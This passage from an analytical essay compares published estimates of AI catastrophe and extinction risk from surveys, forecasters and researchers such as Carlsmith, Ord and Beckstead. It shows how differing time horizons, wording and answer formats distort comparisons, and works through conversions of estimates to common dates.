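Different people gave these figures, in different years and about different outcomes, and the individuals among them chose their own periods, so the figures don't show that anyone ignores time. Suppose Maria expects AGI in the 2030s and gives catastrophe a 10% chance within a decade and 12% within a century. Tom thinks AGI is far off and gives 0.5% for the decade and 10% for the century. If a journalist asks why they are worried, Maria will probably talk about the next decade and Tom about the century. A table of those answers would show 10% for both periods, even though Maria and Tom both adjusted their estimates for time.

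Estimates also differ widely when they cover the same period. The safety leaders' estimate of 25% by 2100 is more than sixty times the superforecasters' 0.38% by the same year. Hadshar also lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005% for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. Ord's estimate for the same outcome and end date is 20,000 times as high.

Part of the variation comes from how the outcome is defined. Hadshar cites Carlsmith's estimates of about 14% for a catastrophe by 2070 and 5% for an *existential* catastrophe. The 14% is the product of Carlsmith's first four steps: that powerful planning AI becomes feasible (65%), that people have strong incentives to use it (80%), that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (40%), and that some system seeks power in a way that does great harm (65%). Carlsmith meant harm of over a trillion dollars,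 which is much less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity, so the 14% doesn't really belong beside the tournament's forecasts of catastrophe, where Hadshar puts it.

In the 2008 survey, which Hadshar cites as Sandberg and Bostrom, the figure was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people and for it causing extinction. Respondents may have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. They may also have paid little attention to the number of deaths, like the people who offered about $80 to save birds regardless of how many there were.

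### One group, two periods

The 2020 survey is more useful than the rest of the table because the same researchers answered for two periods. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports median estimates of about 10% overall and about 5% in the next fifty years, and means of 23% and 12%. On either measure, about half of the estimated risk falls within fifty years.

That proportion seems sensible for 2020. If powerful AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, and half of the possible arrivals fall within fifty years, then half of the danger should too. Carlsmith's estimate of a 65% chance that such AI becomes feasible by 2070 would suggest a slightly larger share. But respondents chose from a menu of answers that rose in steps of five percentage points above 10%, so we shouldn't read much into the difference. The two medians may also come from different respondents, and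 anyone who saw both questions had a hint that the period mattered.

The people surveyed in 2021 had similar jobs to those surveyed in 2020, and many worked for the same organisations. The 2021 questions had no stated period, so the answers should be comparable with the 10% for "any time" nine months earlier. The medians were 20% for a drastically worse future caused by too little technical safety research, and 30% for one caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. The 2020 figure should have been higher because that question also covered war and deliberate misuse, but it was a third to a half of the 2021 medians.

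There are several possible reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI, employed 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, but 1 of 43 in 2020. Respondents in 2020 chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have led them to think low answers were normal, whereas respondents in 2021 wrote in a number. Some people may also have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's value as "drastically less", while others were thinking of a nearly total loss.

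The median changed by a factor of two when one group considered a different period, and by a factor of two or three when a similar group answered a differently worded question. A reader comparing a survey about fifty years with one about all time could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of time, or miss an effect of time because the difference in wording offset it.

### What polls ask the public

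The best-known poll question about AI extinction is whether reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that it should. The question specifies no time period or probability, so someone could agree because they expect disaster within five years or because they think a 1% chance over two centuries is worth preventing.

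In March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked people attending Soares's Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, for the probability of an AI catastrophe. They used the AI Impacts wording that sets no time period, which had produced a median of 5% among AI researchers, and told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

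These figures are high partly because the people who chose to attend were already worried, and partly because the question excludes futures in which governments step in. They can't be compared with an ordinary estimate for 2100 without estimating how likely it is that nobody will intervene. The answer ranges are also too wide to detect a modest effect of the time horizon. Someone who put the risk at 58% for all time and 42% for this century would tick the same box for both.

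About an hour of talk and discussion raised the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%, although the question specified no time period before or after. This 6.4-point rise is more than three times the gap between AI researchers whose question specified a century and those whose question didn't.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about several dates, and the college graduates it surveyed gave a higher median estimate of the probability of AI extinction for later dates. A better test of whether the period affects the public's answers would give each person one randomly chosen period, as the Good Judgment Project did when it asked about Assad. The YouGov poll and the Harvard survey did not vary the period, so we can't tell from them whether it affects the answers.

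### When the end date stays put

Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5% when the window was about 49 years long. If he thought every year equally dangerous and never changed his mind, his estimate for the remaining years should fall to about 4.4% at the end of 2026, 2% in 2050 and 1% in 2060. Repeating the 5% in 2060 would imply a yearly danger about five times as high as in his original estimate.

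He wouldn't have to lower his estimate so soon if he expected the danger to begin only in the 2040s, because the years before 2040 would account for almost none of the risk he estimated.

Carlsmith changed his mind in 2022 and raised his estimate to over 10%, at least doubling it. At a constant hazard, the passing of one year should have lowered it by about a tenth of a percentage point. Before the change, his estimate was almost exactly in proportion to Ord's, with half the probability for half the time. Afterwards the two were about equal, or Carlsmith's was higher. A chart of their figures would have made the two men seem to account carefully for the horizon in 2021 and ignore it completely in 2022, though neither need have changed how he treated it.

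Metaculus forecasts also rose. In January 2025, Metaculus showed a 1% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and by October it showed 2%. Nine months is about a hundredth of the time left until 2100, so the shorter window should have made no visible difference. The rise may be smaller than it looks, since a change from 1.4% to 1.6% would be rounded to a change from 1% to 2%, and the number of forecasters grew from 44 to 76.

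The mean in January was 19.1%, nineteen times the median, because a few people gave very high answers. "The Metaculus forecast" can therefore differ greatly depending on which of the two is quoted. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had a similar gap in October 2024, with a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. Its window starts when AGI arrives, so the forecast isn't tied to a calendar date.

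Similar percentages can also imply very different annual risks if they cover different periods. In 2020 Ord gave 10% for a century, and in 2026 Hubinger gave more than 10% for a decade. Spread evenly, Ord's estimate is about 0.1% a year and Hubinger's is more than 1%, over ten times as much. Someone who gave both estimates would have become far more worried about the near future, unless they already thought in 2020 that most of the century's risk lay in the years around 2030.

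### Converting an estimate to another date

To compare estimates fairly, analysts sometimes convert them to the same horizon. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this for the Future Fund, a charitable fund that wanted to know whether its assumptions about AI were wrong. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change them. The assumptions, which were Nick Beckstead's own probabilities, were these:

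- a 20% chance of AGI by the start of 2043
- a 60% chance of AGI by the start of 2100
- a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential through loss of control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070.

None of these is a probability of catastrophe by 2070. To calculate one, Hadshar assumed that the chance of AGI rises in a straight line from 20% by 2043 to 60% by 2100. The first 27 of those 57 years add about 19 percentage points, which makes the chance of AGI by 2070 about 39%. Multiplying that by 15% gives a 5.8% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

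Beckstead had described a different curve. He thought AGI about twice as likely to arrive in a year near the beginning of the period as in a year near the end of the century. With a steady decline between the two, the chance of AGI by 2070 comes to 41%, and the chance of catastrophe to 6.2%. The table shows how far other assumptions could move the result. (Only the 5.8% is Hadshar's.)

| Assumption about timing | Catastrophe by 2070 |
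|---|---|
| No chance of AGI between 2043 and 2070 | 3.0% |
| Straight line, catastrophe ten years after AGI | 4.8% |
| Straight line, catastrophe soon after AGI | 5.8% |
| Beckstead's declining curve, catastrophe soon after AGI | 6.2% |
| No chance of AGI between 2070 and 2100 | 9.0% |

The delay between AGI and catastrophe matters because Beckstead's 15% has a deadline for AGI but none for the catastrophe. If AGI is built in 2068 and humans lose control of it in 2075, that counts towards the 15%, but not towards a catastrophe by 2070. Hadshar's conversion applies the AGI deadline to the catastrophe too.

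The result depends less on the choice of curve here than on the probabilities that go into it. Hadshar also converted the lower set of figures that would have won a prize (a 7% risk, with a 10% chance of AGI by 2043 and 30% by 2100) and got 1.4% by 2070. The upper set had no figure for 2100, but its 35% risk and 45% chance of AGI by 2043 imply at least 16% by 2070.

Converting an estimate to a much later date is less reliable. Starting from 5.8% by 2070, a constant hazard gives about 9.4% by 2100. If we instead assume that the danger comes from AGI, and that the 15% chance of catastrophe given AGI still applies if it arrives later, we get 9%. The two results are close because Beckstead spread the probability of AGI's arrival fairly evenly over the century. But by 2200 the constant hazard gives 20%, while the method based on AGI gives at most 15%, even if AGI is certain to arrive.

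An analyst could replace these assumptions with a timing curve from Metaculus forecasters. The page for jzima (2017), *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, shows a related question about when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300. In November 2025, the median answer of 71 forecasters was July 2046, with the middle half of the probability between July 2033 and 2084. Applying this curve to the 2% for 2100 gives 1% to 1.3% by mid-2046 and 0.5% to 0.7% by mid-2033. A constant hazard would give only about 0.6% and 0.2% by those dates.

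The weakness of this conversion is that it assumes the people who forecast when extinction would happen agree with those who forecast whether it would. Someone who thinks AI extinction very unlikely may still have answered the question about its date, and her answer counts as much there as that of someone who expects it. Metaculus forecasters don't even agree closely about 2100. jzima's question, which covers extinction from every cause, stood at 1%, half the figure for AI alone. The two figures are consistent only if AI is at least as likely to leave a few thousand people alive as to kill everyone, because a few thousand survivors would satisfy the AI question but not jzima's.
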